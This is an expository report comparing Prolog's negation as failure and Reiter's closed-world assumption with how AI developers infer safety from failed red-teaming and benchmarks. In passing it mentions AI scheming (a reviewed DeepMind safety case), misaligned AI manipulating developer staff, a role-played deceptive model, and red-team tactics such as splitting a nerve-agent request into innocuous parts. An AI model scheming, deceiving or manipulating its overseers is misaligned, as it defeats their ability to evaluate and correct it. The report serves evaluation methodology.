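# Treating failure to find a safety problem as evidence of safety: negation as failure and the closed-world assumption in AI evaluation reports

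## Concluding that something is absent because a search did not find it

In logic programming, a computer answers questions by searching for proofs. Under a rule called negation as failure, it infers that a statement is false when it fails to find a proof of it. People who test AI for dangers often reason in a similar way. They try to make a model do something harmful and fail, and the developer reports that the model cannot do it. Logicians have studied since the 1970s when the programming rule gives correct answers, and much of what they found is also relevant to AI testing because the two inferences have the same form.

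A traveller who wants to leave for York at noon reads the whole railway timetable, sees departures only at nine and three, and concludes that no train leaves at noon. The timetable contains no statement about noon. *Logic Programming and Negation* (Apt and Bol, 1994) calls this a classic example of useful negative conclusions, because a timetable states the connections explicitly and leaves their absence implicit.

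In an invented but ordinary case, a company hires a dozen people to spend two weeks trying to get instructions for making a nerve agent from its new chatbot. They ask directly, pose as chemists, and split the question into innocent-looking parts, but get nothing usable. The company concludes that the chatbot will not produce such instructions.

Both arguments run like this:

> If the thing were there, this search would have found it.
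> The search did not find it.
> So the thing is not there.

Anyone who accepts the two premises has to accept the conclusion. Logicians call this pattern *modus tollens*, and Cummings (2020), in *Arguing from Ignorance*, lays out a train argument in this form. The second premise seldom causes much trouble, since searchers usually know whether they found something. Nearly all the difficulty is in justifying the first. The traveller can rely on it because railways print a list of every train they run. No comparable list exists for a chatbot, so the company has to base the first premise on who the attackers were, how long they had and what they thought of trying.

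### Facts, rules and the search for a proof

A logic program consists of facts, which the program takes as true, and rules, by which one statement holds if certain others do. Here is a very small one in Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, whose creation in 1973 Apt, in *The Logic Programming Paradigm and Prolog*, traces to Alain Colmerauer's work on processing natural language:

```
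train(york, 9).
bus(york, 15).
leaves(Town, Hour) :- train(Town, Hour).
leaves(Town, Hour) :- bus(Town, Hour).
```

The first two lines are the facts that a train leaves for York at nine and a bus leaves for York at three in the afternoon. The other two are rules, in which capitalized words are variables that can stand for any town or hour, and `:-` means "if". Together, the rules mean that something leaves for a town at a given hour if a train or a bus does.

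A query is a question that a user puts to the program. With the query `leaves(york, 12)`, the user asks whether anything leaves for York at noon. Prolog searches for a proof by working backwards from the query. It finds the train rule, whose left-hand side matches, and now has to prove `train(york, 12)`. This fails because the only fact about trains has a 9 where the query has a 12. Prolog then backtracks, which means it goes back to the last point where it had a choice, and tries the bus rule. It now has to prove `bus(york, 12)`, which also fails because the only bus goes at 15. No other line matches, so Prolog returns `no`. For `leaves(york, 15)`, the search would also have failed on the train rule, but then succeeded on the bus rule.

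Strictly, that "no" means only that the program contains no proof. Facts and rules of this kind can only assert things, so the four lines cannot rule out a noon departure. Negation as failure is the rule that permits the extra step from "no proof" to "nothing leaves at noon". Denecker, Truszczynski and Vennekens (2017), in *About negation-as-failure and the informal semantics of Logic Programming*, date its arrival in Prolog to 1975. The new conclusions did not follow on the reading of programs that people then accepted, yet in many applications they were plainly right. Denecker and colleagues explain that the step is sound where the program's information is complete, so that it determines whether every statement of the relevant kind is true or false, and where the search would find any proof that exists. The closed-world assumption is the assumption that whatever the record does not prove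 is false.

### How developers test AI models

An AI evaluation is an organised attempt to find out how a model behaves or what it can do. The simplest kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring the answers. AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and a model that refuses all of them gets a perfect score. That score covers the hazards the benchmark's makers had in mind. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only predefined, known risks.

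In red-teaming, people attack the model and change their methods as they learn how it responds. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) calls this adaptability a key advantage over benchmarks, but notes that red teams have missed various faults in general-purpose models. AI developers also use the term loosely, so a report that a red team found nothing can reflect very different amounts of searching. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six published exercises and found red teams made up of handpicked experts, of crowd workers, and of other language models. Crowd workers with little time tended to concentrate on risks where harmful output was easy to elicit, which may have left the harder ones entirely untested.

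A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has an ability that could do serious damage, such as breaking into a computer network. Testers can give the model the dangerous task itself in a realistic scenario, or they can test for a skill that the task requires. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) discusses both methods for an AI that manipulates its developer's staff. The direct method needs human participants whom the model can try to manipulate. With the indirect method, testers check whether the model lacks a required skill, such as the ability to plan strategically or to model what other people believe.

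The real task is often too dangerous or expensive to stage, so testers use a proxy, an easier or safer task whose results they expect to predict results on the real one. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list the validity of such proxies among the core assumptions behind AI evaluations. Two others are that the testers have thought of all the important threats and that their elicitation (the prompting, tools, training and effort they used to bring out what the model can do) was adequate. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions well, and they want regulators to make developers state and defend them.

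A test result usually has practical consequences because of a capability threshold, a level of ability that a developer describes in advance, with a commitment to add safeguards or hold the model back if it reaches that level. If a model fails the test tasks, the developer counts it as below the threshold and can release it with ordinary protections. The developer then reports the results in a system card, a document published alongside the model that describes its tests, their outcomes and the safeguards. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes the usual sequence: the laboratory assembles prompts, scores the responses, compares the outcome with earlier models or with a threshold, and presents it as evidence that the model is safe enough to deploy.

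*When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* accepts that a system card has to leave out detail, and asks only that readers be able to follow the steps from task to result, from result to threshold, and on to the judgement about the remaining risk. Some developers give readers very little to follow. Meta said that it had tested its Llama 3.1 model for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but *Mind the Mitigation Gap* found just one vague sentence on the outcome: "We have not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Taken literally, that sentence reports only that Meta's tests did not find a meaningful uplift. A reader who concludes that the model gives no such help is assuming, without being told, that the tests would have detected it.

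### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a model can do, given suitable prompts, tools and effort, while a propensity is something it tends to do under particular conditions. For example, most locksmiths are capable of opening a neighbour's front door, but very few do it.

In a role-play by the blogger nostalgebraist, described in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, Claude Opus 4 played a deceptive AI very convincingly. Its system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts) pushed it hard towards that role. The role-play shows that the model can produce deceptive behaviour in fiction, but it offers almost no evidence about whether the model tends to deceive anyone when nobody has asked it to play a deceptive character.

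One success shows that a model has a capability, but finding no successes shows much less, because the claim "the model cannot do this" covers every prompt and tool that anyone might try later. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a distinction between competence (having an ability) and performance (displaying it successfully), and warns that a failed performance does not necessarily mean the competence is missing. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, similarly notes that when a model fails a test, it may have a real limitation or the testers may have failed to draw the ability out.

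Outside reviewers raised this objection to Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models lacked the abilities needed for scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers do not share. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the evaluations measured behaviour in specific tasks, but the safety claim was that the model lacked dangerous internal capabilities. The reviewers also thought that the tests of situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, were too narrow to support the claim.

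A claim about propensity is about frequency. One bad output in a million conversations does not refute "the model rarely does this", and a test that finds no bad outputs can support the claim without showing that the behaviour is impossible. The strength of that support depends on how closely the test conversations resemble those in actual use. Kaur points out that a harm rate does not depend on the model alone. Changing how testers elicit or score responses changes the rate, even though the model stays the same.

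### Arguments from ignorance

Philosophers use the name "argument from ignorance" for reasoning from "there is no evidence that it is so" to "it is not so". Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) note in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* that textbooks since John Locke have widely presented it as a fallacy. Cummings collects some severe verdicts on it, including Robinson's from 1971 that "ignorance is not one of the sources of knowledge".

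If that were the whole story, nobody could use a timetable. Cummings herself defends the argument where two conditions hold: the record contains all the relevant information, and someone competent has searched it thoroughly. An old timetable, or one with pages missing, fails on completeness. If epidemiologists test 10,000 restaurant workers for hepatitis A and then read only 2,500 of the results, the record may be fine but the search is not. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* gives the standard test in one line, "if p were true, then p would be known to be true", which is the first premise of the train argument in general form. (The paper goes on to present arguments from ignorance that it considers sound even where this condition need not hold.)

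Her favourable medical example is a drug trial with 10,000 patients in five countries. Independent experts review the results, find no evidence of harm, and conclude that the drug does no harm. This conclusion seems a little generous, because a trial of that size would very probably expose a side effect that affects one patient in a hundred but would most likely miss one that affects one in 100,000. The argument is worded the same way for common and rare harms, but it is good only for common ones.

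This inference was unsound in the case of BSE, a cattle disease. In the 1980s the British public heard that beef was safe because there was no evidence that BSE could pass to humans. Scientists already knew that diseases of this type take years to cause symptoms, so there could have been no evidence in the early months even if people were catching it. In 1996 the British government acknowledged a probable link to a fatal brain disease in humans.

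Meta made the same mistake when it concluded from its own cybersecurity tests that a model had no dangerous abilities in that area. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and on one set the model's performance rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion was still true, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, which recounts the episode. But Meta's tests gave it no good reason to believe that conclusion, because they missed abilities that the model did have.

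### Work on related questions

No published work appears to compare negation as failure with AI evaluation. Evaluators do not describe their practice in terms of logic programming; this report applies those terms to it. The most closely related work is *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which uses a logic programming system to check assurance cases, structured arguments that a system meets its safety or security requirements. When a claim in such an argument has no proof, the logic programming system uses negation as failure to explain in detail why.

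In AI evaluation, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* treats almost the same question as a statistical problem of how many failed trials it takes to show that a model's success rate is below a chosen level. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the convention that the absence of a warning signal counts as "Unresolved, not safe".

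Several experiments from 2026 test how language models themselves reason about negation and missing information. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tests whether models can follow a specified reading of "not" in a logic program, and *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests whether they recognise when missing information justifies the answer "no". In *ClosureBench* (2026), models receive an incomplete record and an instruction on how to treat missing information. Some answer "unknown" even when the prompt declares the relevant part of the record complete, which makes "false" the correct answer. An overall score can easily hide this kind of mistake. On this benchmark, a procedure that treats missing information the same way regardless of the instruction gets 70% of the answers right but fails every time the instruction changes the correct answer.

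## How a logic program derives a negative from a failed proof

The timetable program could answer "no", but none of its rules contained a "not". Rules in larger programs often do: one thing holds if another does not. Brass (2017), in *Logic Programming and Deductive Databases*, teaches this with a library that owns two books. Slightly simplified and written in Prolog, the program looks like this:

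```
book(ull89, ullman).
book(llo87, lloyd).
borrowed(ull89).
available(Author) :- book(Id, Author), \+ borrowed(Id).
```

The first two lines give each book's catalogue number and author, and the third records that Ullman's book is on loan. In the rule, the comma means "and", and `\+` is Prolog's sign for "not". An author is available if the library has a book by that author and the book is not on loan. No line states that Lloyd's book is on the shelf.

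### One search inside another

Suppose a user enters the query `available(lloyd)`. Prolog looks for a matching fact or rule head (the part of a rule before `:-`) and finds the rule, with `Author` standing for `lloyd`. It replaces the query with the rule's two conditions, which become subgoals, statements it has to prove in turn. The first, `book(Id, lloyd)`, does not match the fact about Ullman's book but does match the one about Lloyd's, which sets `Id` to `llo87`. That leaves one subgoal, `\+ borrowed(llo87)`.

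No fact or rule head in the program can match `\+ borrowed(llo87)` directly, because they are all positive. Prolog therefore starts a separate search for a proof of `borrowed(llo87)`. The program's only fact about borrowing concerns a different book, and it has no rules about borrowing, so this search fails. Prolog then returns to the main search, counts `\+ borrowed(llo87)` as proved, finds no further subgoals and answers yes.

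With `available(ullman)`, the side search is for `borrowed(ull89)`, and it succeeds. The negated subgoal therefore fails, and the query fails too because the library has no other book by Ullman. If the user had entered `\+ available(ullman)`, the answer would have been yes, because `available(ullman)` fails as a result of the successful search for `borrowed(ull89)`.

Logicians call this procedure SLDNF resolution. "SL" stands for linear resolution with a selection function, an earlier method of automatic proof, "D" for definite clauses, which are facts and rules without negation, and "NF" for negation as failure. Kowalski (1988), in *The Early Years of Logic Programming*, recalls that the version without negation was first called Lush. Apt and Bol give two rules for negated subgoals:

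> "not A" succeeds if A finitely fails.
> "not A" finitely fails if A succeeds.

The word "finitely" refers to the search tree, which starts from the query A and branches wherever more than one fact or rule could apply. A branch succeeds when it has no subgoals left and fails when its next subgoal matches no fact or rule. The query finitely fails if the tree is finite and every branch fails. One successful branch is enough to prove A, so the program can derive "not A" only after every branch has failed.

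### Why the search has to end

A simpler rule would be to infer "not A" whenever no proof of A exists, but no computer can follow that rule in every case. Logic programs can imitate any other computer program, so a programmer can write one in which the statement `stops` has a proof exactly when the imitated program eventually stops. A search that gives every branch its turn will find the proof if there is one, but if there is none, the search may never end. A general method for recognising that a statement has no proof would therefore also identify the computer programs that run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that. Whether a statement is unprovable is thus undecidable, and Apt and Bol note that this is so even for programs without negation.

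Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, proposed a rule by which a machine can infer the negation of a statement when every possible proof of the statement fails. The failure has to be finite, because a computer can check that every branch of a finished search tree failed. A computer cannot always predict whether a search will finish, and the program draws no conclusion until it does.

The cost is that some correct negatives remain out of reach. The standard example has a single line:

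```
p :- p.
```

The clause `p :- p.` means that p holds if p holds. To prove p, Prolog must first prove p, so its search follows one branch that never ends. The query `\+ p` starts a side search for p, so it never returns. Since p neither succeeds nor finitely fails, the program can conclude neither p nor "not p".

A person can see that p has no proof, because any proof of p would need an earlier proof of p. Under the closed-world assumption, p is therefore false. Simpson (2012), in *Logic Programming Theory Lecture 8*, uses this program to show that the assumption yields more negatives than Prolog's search can derive.

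Ordinary programs can loop in the same way. A programmer might reasonably include the rule that X is Y's sibling if Y is X's sibling:

```
sibling(ann, joe).
sibling(X, Y) :- sibling(Y, X).
```

If a user asks whether Ann and Tom are siblings, Prolog tries to prove that Tom and Ann are, then that Ann and Tom are, and keeps alternating between the two without reaching an answer.

Loops of this kind also exposed a problem in the definition of SLDNF resolution that Lloyd published in 1987. The query "not p" had no search tree, which made the definition useless for studying whether programs terminate. Apt and Bol use a later definition, by Apt and Doets, in which the main search and all side searches grow together, round by round. Under this definition, the main search for "not p" stays unchanged while the side search for p grows forever.

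An endless side search does no harm if it also contains a success. Apt and Bol illustrate this with the following program:

```
p :- \+ q.
q.
q :- q.
```

The side search for q succeeds immediately because q is a fact, even though its other branch could run forever. That one success is enough to make "not q" fail, so p fails too.

For some programs, a programmer can be sure in advance that the search will end. Apt and Bol call a program acyclic if every variable-free statement can be given a whole number, zero or higher, so that the head of a rule always has a higher number than each of its conditions. Each use of a rule then replaces a statement with lower-numbered ones. This cannot continue forever, so the search for any variable-free query is finite. The library program is acyclic because statements about availability can be numbered 1 and all others 0. The program `p :- p` is not acyclic,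 because p would need a higher number than itself.

### Exhausted, still running, or stopped at a limit

If a search has not produced a proof of p, it may have tried everything and ended, it may still be running, or someone may have stopped it. Clark's rule permits "not p" only in the first case.

A search that is still running may yet find a proof. In Prolog, it may also run for ever although a very short proof exists:

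```
p :- p.
p.
```

The second line states p outright. But Prolog follows one branch at a time, in the order of the lines, so it gets stuck on the first line and never reaches the second. *The birth of Prolog* acknowledges that this search method could miss proofs when a branch was infinite. Colmerauer and Roussel (1992) accepted this for simplicity and left it to programmers to ensure their programs terminated. Kowalski, who came from theorem proving, at first found this hard to accept.

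A limit on time or steps guarantees that the search stops, but it can also stop the search before it reaches a proof that exists. Suppose a railway has fifty stations in a row, each linked to the next, and a program proves that two stations are connected by following the links. Connecting the first station to the last takes 49 links. If the program stops after 20 and treats that as failure, it will wrongly conclude that the two stations are not connected. The search has shown only that no route of 20 links or fewer exists.

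Prolog could safely abandon a branch early in one special case, when the program has no negation and the attempt to prove a variable-free subgoal leads back to that same subgoal. This is safe because any proof that relied on the repetition would contain a shorter proof of the subgoal. Micro Planner, a programming language from MIT, had a command for catching such repetitions, which the *Micro Planner Alternate Reference Manual* (Baumgart, 1972) describes as a test for "one kind of infinite loop". Other kinds never repeat a subgoal. For example, if a rule gives a number a property whenever the next number has it, the search goes from 1 to 2 to 3 and so on.

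Apt and Bol describe a proposal by Fitting in which a query can succeed, fail or diverge. A query diverges when the search never settles. If a search stops at a limit set by how long someone was prepared to wait, it does not show which of these outcomes the query would have had.

Red-team exercises on AI models typically end at a limit, such as the two weeks in the invented chatbot example, whether or not the attackers have run out of ideas. A benchmark can be completed, but it covers only its own list of tests, whereas a finitely failed search tree covers every proof that the program allows. Clark's rule would therefore not permit inferring a negative about the model's behaviour in general from either kind of test. The rule does not address how probable the tests make that negative.

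### Negated queries that contain a variable

Even a search that ends can produce a wrong negative. Apt and Bol show this with a program called NUMBERS:

```
positive(X) :- \+ zero(X).
zero(0).
```

The program's rule is that anything other than zero is positive, which is reasonable if there are no negative numbers. For the query `positive(1)`, the side search for `zero(1)` fails, so Prolog answers yes.

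If the user enters `positive(X)` to find out whether anything is positive, the side search is for `zero(X)`, where `X` is unbound (it has no value yet). This matches the fact `zero(0)`, so the search succeeds, the negated subgoal fails and Prolog answers no. The program's answers now imply both that 1 is positive and that nothing is. According to Apt and Bol, most Prolog systems will give both answers, so Prolog is not sound, meaning that it can derive things that are false.

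The user wanted to know whether some number is not zero, but the side search finds that some number is zero. Both statements are true, yet the procedure treats the second as refuting the first. In a shorter example from the Chennai Mathematical Institute, the query `not(X=5)` likewise gets the answer "No" because `X` could be 5.

Clark's remedy was to let the procedure take up a negated subgoal only if it contains no variables. The library rule complies, because `book(Id, Author)` comes first and fixes `Id`. Swapping the two conditions shows what can go wrong:

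```
available(Author) :- \+ borrowed(Id), book(Id, Author).
```

In logic, the order of two conditions joined by "and" makes no difference, but Prolog evaluates them from left to right and does not enforce Clark's restriction. For the query `available(lloyd)`, it now begins with a side search for any borrowed book, finds Ullman's, and concludes that Lloyd is unavailable.

Under Clark's restriction, the query `positive(X)` gets no answer, because the only subgoal left is a negated one with a variable, which the procedure may not evaluate. Logicians say that such a query flounders. No algorithm can determine in every case whether a query will flounder, so programmers need a test they can apply by reading the program. The best-known test, from Lloyd and Topor, requires every variable in a rule to appear in at least one condition without a "not". NUMBERS fails this test, but would pass with an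 extra condition that `X` is on a given list of numbers. Apt and Bol object that the test also excludes many natural programs.

Another solution is to postpone the side search until the variables have values. ECLiPSe's *~ +Goal*, a manual page for another Prolog system, describes a "not" that does this. It avoids the contradiction in NUMBERS, but it sometimes waits when ordinary negation as failure would have given the right answer immediately.

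A sentence such as "the model does not explain how to make nerve agents" also leaves a variable open, because it does not specify which prompts it covers.

### From Planner to Clark's paper

Programmers were using negation as failure before anyone had worked out when it was correct. Kowalski credits Absys, a language from the University of Aberdeen, with anticipating it. Another predecessor was Planner, which Carl Hewitt designed for programming robots. Micro Planner, a partial implementation of Planner, had a command for negation as failure called THNOT. In Baumgart's example, the database lists three hackers, Nelson, Holloway and Greenblatt, and places Greenblatt at MAC, a computing project at MIT. The program looks for hackers it cannot prove to be at MAC, and reports that Nelson and Holloway are elsewhere, at SC. The database contains nothing about where either of them is. If Nelson had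 been at MAC and somebody had forgotten to enter it, the output would have been the same.

The first large Prolog program, which conversed in French, could leave a question open instead of answering "no" when it found no proof. In 1972, its makers in Marseille told it that every psychiatrist is a person, that every person a psychiatrist analyses is sick, and that Jacques is a psychiatrist in Marseille. When asked whether Jacques was sick, it replied "I don't know".

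The 1973 version of Prolog introduced the cut, a command that stops Prolog from going back to alternatives it has not yet tried. With it, programmers could define negation in two lines, which in modern notation are:

```
not(X) :- X, !, fail.
not(X).
```

Prolog first tries to prove `X`. If it succeeds, the cut (`!`) blocks the second line, and `fail` makes the whole query fail. If it cannot prove `X`, it moves on to the second line, which always succeeds. Colmerauer and Roussel call this form of negation "simplified and reductive in its semantics" but extremely useful. They give an early example, a flight planner that uses this definition to avoid passing through the same city twice. The negative is reliable there because the program itself keeps the list of cities visited and can check all of it. Denecker and colleagues date the rule's arrival in Prolog to 1975, the year of Roussel's manual.

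Neither line checks whether `X` contains an unbound variable. Clark's 1978 paper added the restriction that it must not. The paper also justified the rule by showing that its negative conclusions follow logically if the program's facts and rules are assumed to cover every way a statement can be true.

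## The closed-world assumption and what makes it true

The closed-world assumption is the database counterpart of Clark's assumption that a program leaves nothing out. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, put it informally as "everything that you don't know to be true may be assumed false".

His first example is an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. A user who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse concludes that the flight does not connect them, so the airline never has to record the connections its flights do not make.

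His second example shows what happens without the assumption. A school's database lists four teachers (a, b, c and d) and three students (A, B and C). Teacher a teaches A and B, teacher b teaches B, and teacher c teaches C. If someone asks who does not teach B, the natural answer is c and d. Ordinary logic gives no names, because the database contains no facts about who does not teach whom. To get the natural answers to questions like this, somebody would have to add eight negative facts, one for each unlisted teacher-student pair.

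Eight extra facts would be easy to store, but negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones. For an airline with 1,000 flights and 200 airports, a complete list of the connections its flights do not make would have almost 40 million entries. Reiter's solution is to store only the positive facts and treat a missing entry as a "no". He says this "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If nobody at the school knew whether a teaches C, a missing entry could mean either "no" or "unknown", and the method would be unreliable. Reiter thought most applications met the requirement of total knowledge.

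### The formal definition

Counting every unlisted statement as false works for a plain list but not for a database with rules. Another of Reiter's examples is an inventory with three suppliers and seven parts. One entry is that a company called Acme supplies part p1, and one rule is that whoever supplies a part also supplies its subparts. Part p3 is a subpart of p1, so Acme supplies p3 even though no entry lists this. The formal definition therefore depends on what the database entails, meaning what must be true if everything in the database is true:

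> For every variable-free atomic statement A that the database does not entail, add "not A".

An atomic statement applies one predicate to named things, as `train(york, 12)` does. In symbols, with DB for the original database, the closed database is

> DB ∪ {¬A : A is atomic and variable-free, and DB does not entail A}

The inventory has 21 possible pairs of supplier and part. The database lists three as true and entails eight more, so closure (adding the negations) makes the other ten false. Reiter proved that a machine can answer closed-world queries without writing these negations out. For example, to find the suppliers that do not supply p3, it finds the ones that do and removes them from the list of all suppliers.

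After closure, every variable-free atomic statement is either entailed or has its negation in the database. None is left unknown.

### When closure contradicts the database

Some databases contain no contradiction until closure creates one. Reiter's counterexample is a database with a single statement:

> Pa or Pb

Suppose a and b are fuses, P means "has blown", and an electrician's database records that one of the fuses has blown but not which. The database does not entail Pa, because b might be the blown one, so closure adds "not Pa". It adds "not Pb" for the same reason. The database now implies both that at least one fuse has blown and that neither has. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the closed database is useless.

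Reiter did not know how to describe exactly which databases stay consistent under closure, but he proved that all consistent Horn databases do. A clause is one or more statements joined by "or", any of which may be negated. It is Horn if at most one of its statements is not negated, and a database is Horn if all its clauses are. The rule "p if q" is Horn because it is equivalent to "p or not q", in which only p is not negated. Prolog facts and Prolog rules without "not" also have only one statement that is not negated, so they are all Horn. "Pa or Pb" is not Horn because neither of its statements is negated.

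The theorem holds because a consistent Horn database has a smallest possible state of affairs. In this state, the only true atomic statements are those that are true in every state of affairs where the whole database is true. *Deductive database theories* (Grant and Minker, 1989) gives a result by van Emden and Kowalski that a Horn database is itself true in this smallest state. The atomic statements true there are exactly those the database entails, so all the negations that closure adds are also true there. The database and these negations can therefore all be true together, which makes them consistent.

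This fails for the fuses. The database allows three states: only a has blown, only b has, or both have. No atomic statement is true in all three, so keeping only what they share leaves a state in which neither fuse has blown, which the database rules out.

For databases with "or", Jack Minker proposed a weaker rule in 1982, the generalized closed-world assumption. It adds "not A" only if A is false in every minimal state, meaning a state that would no longer satisfy the database if any of its true atomic statements became false. The fuse database has two minimal states, one in which only a has blown and one in which only b has. Since each fuse has blown in one of them, the rule adds neither negation, which avoids the contradiction but leaves the state of a and b unknown. If the electrician's list also includes a fuse c with no information about it, c has blown in neither minimal state, so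 the rule adds that c has not blown. Wang and Zhou (2001) call the generalized closed-world assumption one of the most important rules for drawing negative conclusions from databases.

### Clark's completion

Clark reached negative conclusions by a different route. Instead of adding negations one by one, he strengthened the program's rules by reading "if" as "if and only if". The result is called the program's completion. For the timetable program, whose four lines could not rule out a noon departure by themselves, it looks like this:

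```
leaves(Town, Hour)  if and only if  train(Town, Hour) or bus(Town, Hour)
train(Town, Hour)   if and only if  Town = york and Hour = 9
bus(Town, Hour)     if and only if  Town = york and Hour = 15
```

Apt and Bol note that the timing matters when "if" is changed to "if and only if". The program has two rules about departures, one for trains and one for buses, and they must be merged into one before the change. If each rule were changed separately, something would leave at a given hour if and only if a train did, and also if and only if a bus did, so trains and buses would have to run at the same hours.

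The completion also assumes that different names stand for different things, so 12 is neither 9 nor 15. It follows by ordinary logic that no train or bus leaves for York at noon, and therefore that nothing does. This assumption can also cause errors. If a clerk enters a bus's departure time as `midday` and a passenger asks about 12, the program treats them as different times and answers "no".

If a program has no facts or rules for a statement, the completion makes that statement false. *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of an AI textbook, uses a program about household wiring to show how this is useful. The user lists only the switches that are up, and the program takes the rest to be down. This works as long as the user omits a switch only when it is down, not when its position is unknown.

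The completion can also be false because a rule is missing. Simpson illustrates the method with a program in which a person is British if they are English, Scottish or Welsh. The completion adds that nobody else is British, so someone from Belfast who is none of the three counts as not British, although many people in Belfast are British. Adding more facts about who is English, Scottish or Welsh would not correct this.

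### Soundness and completeness

Clark proved that if a variable-free atomic statement A finitely fails, then the program's completion entails "not A", so negation as failure is sound relative to the completion. In *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*, Jaffar, Lassez and Lloyd (1983) proved the converse for Horn programs, that if the completion entails "not A", then A finitely fails. For these programs, the rule is therefore also complete in this sense.

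For the second theorem, A finitely fails if some order of dealing with the subgoals gives a finite search tree in which every branch fails. Prolog always takes the leftmost subgoal first, so it may not find that tree:

```
p :- q, r.
q :- q.
```

The program has no facts or rules for r, so the completion makes r false, which makes p false too. A search that tried r first would fail immediately, but Prolog starts with q and loops forever. A search that eventually tries every subgoal would reach r and stop.

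The program `p :- p`, for which closure gives "not p" although Prolog's search never ends, also separates closure from completion. Its completion is "p if and only if p", which is true whether or not p is, so it entails neither p nor "not p". The three approaches compare as follows:

| Question | Closure | Completion | Prolog's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anything leave for York at noon? | No | No | Fails, so "no" |
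| Is p true, given `p :- q, r` and `q :- q`? | No | No | Never ends |
| Is p true, given `p :- p`? | No | No conclusion | Never ends |

Closure gives the most negatives, but no general method can compute them all. The completion gives fewer, but a program can write it out mechanically.

Rules that contain "not" can cause further problems. The completion of `p :- \+ p` is "p if and only if not p", which is a contradiction. The completion of the two rules `a :- \+ b` and `b :- \+ a` implies that exactly one of a and b is true, but not which one. According to *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, the completion of an acyclic program is always consistent and makes every atomic statement either true or false. A program is acyclic if its atomic statements can be numbered so that each rule's conditions have lower numbers than its head.

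### A consistent database can give false answers

Reiter's theorem guarantees that a closed Horn database does not contradict itself, but not that its answers are true. Suppose Air Canada starts flying from Vancouver to Toulouse as flight 103 and a clerk forgets to enter the flight. The database is still Horn and consistent. Closure adds that flight 103 does not connect the two cities, so a passenger who asks gets a false answer. Checking the database for contradictions would not reveal the mistake, because no other entry conflicts with it.

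*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes correctness from completeness. A database is correct if everything in it is true, and complete for a given question if it contains every true answer to that question. In the paper's example, an entry for Marie Curie correctly lists her Polish citizenship and her Nobel Prize in Physics but leaves out two other citizenships and her Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Under the closed-world assumption, this correct entry implies that she never won the chemistry prize.

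Large gaps are common in databases compiled from many sources. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) reported that Freebase, a large collaborative database, had no place of birth for 71% of the people in it. Under the closed-world assumption, these people were not born anywhere. A rule that everyone was born in one of the listed places would contradict this and expose the problem. But no rule requires a flight between Vancouver and Toulouse, so a database that omits one produces no contradiction.

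*A Knowledge Engineering Primer* (2023) describes a food database that, under the closed-world assumption, lists soy sauce, cream and peanuts as free of gluten. But soy sauce and cream may contain gluten that nobody has recorded yet. A person with coeliac disease who relied on that list could become ill, even if every entry in the database were true.

The closed-world assumption also hides whether anyone checked a negative answer. Reiter proved that, in a consistent Horn database, purely negative clauses have no effect on closed-world answers. If one airline has checked and recorded that flight 103 does not go to Toulouse, and another has never considered the question, both databases return "no".

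The alternative is the open-world assumption, under which a statement is unknown if the database entails neither it nor its negation. This avoids false negatives, but a database that stores only positive facts can then never answer "no". Razniewski and colleagues consider the closed-world assumption reasonable for a company's records of its own staff and orders, for student enrolment and for membership of major sports leagues. In cases like these, making the entry is often part of what makes the fact true. A person becomes a student by completing a formal sign-up, so someone missing from the register is usually not a student.

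When a database only describes facts that exist independently of it, its completeness needs separate evidence. Razniewski and colleagues suggest comparing the database with an outside count. If a reliable source gives the number of physics laureates as 218 and the database lists 218 correct names, none is missing. The count doesn't show whether the laureates' citizenships are complete. Evidence of completeness also matters in one *ClosureBench* scenario, where a service has passed its tests but needs approval before it can go live, and the record contains nothing about approval. If the record of approvals is complete, the service cannot go live, but if the record is incomplete, the answer is unknown.

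### The conditions for inferring "not A"

Nothing in a program itself shows whether its record is complete. Denecker and colleagues demonstrate this with a single rule:

```
p :- \+ q.
```

The program has no facts or rules for q, so its completion makes q false and p true. In the first example, an earthquake has separated a man from his family and he has no news of them. Let q mean that his family is safe and p that he is unhappy. Reading the program as complete implies that his family is not safe, which nobody knows. In the second example, q means that Lincoln is alive and p that he is dead. The same reading gives two true conclusions. The program and the computation are identical in both cases, and only someone who knows where the information came from can tell whether it is right to read the program as complete.

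Denecker and colleagues also state when a failed search justifies the conclusion "not A" in its ordinary sense, that A is false. Let the theory be the program's facts and rules together with any assumption that they are complete, and let A be an atomic statement without variables. Their condition has four parts:

1. The theory settles every statement of A's kind, so that it entails either the statement or its negation.
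2. The search is sound: whatever it reports as proved really does follow from the theory.
3. The search is complete: if the theory entails A, the search will find a proof of A.
4. The search for A has ended without finding a proof.

If the theory entailed A, the search would have found a proof, by condition 3. It ended without one, so the theory does not entail A. By condition 1, the theory therefore entails "not A". Condition 2 matters because one search may depend on whether another succeeds. In the library program, a mistaken proof that a book was on loan would make the search for an available copy fail, and the program would wrongly report that none was available.

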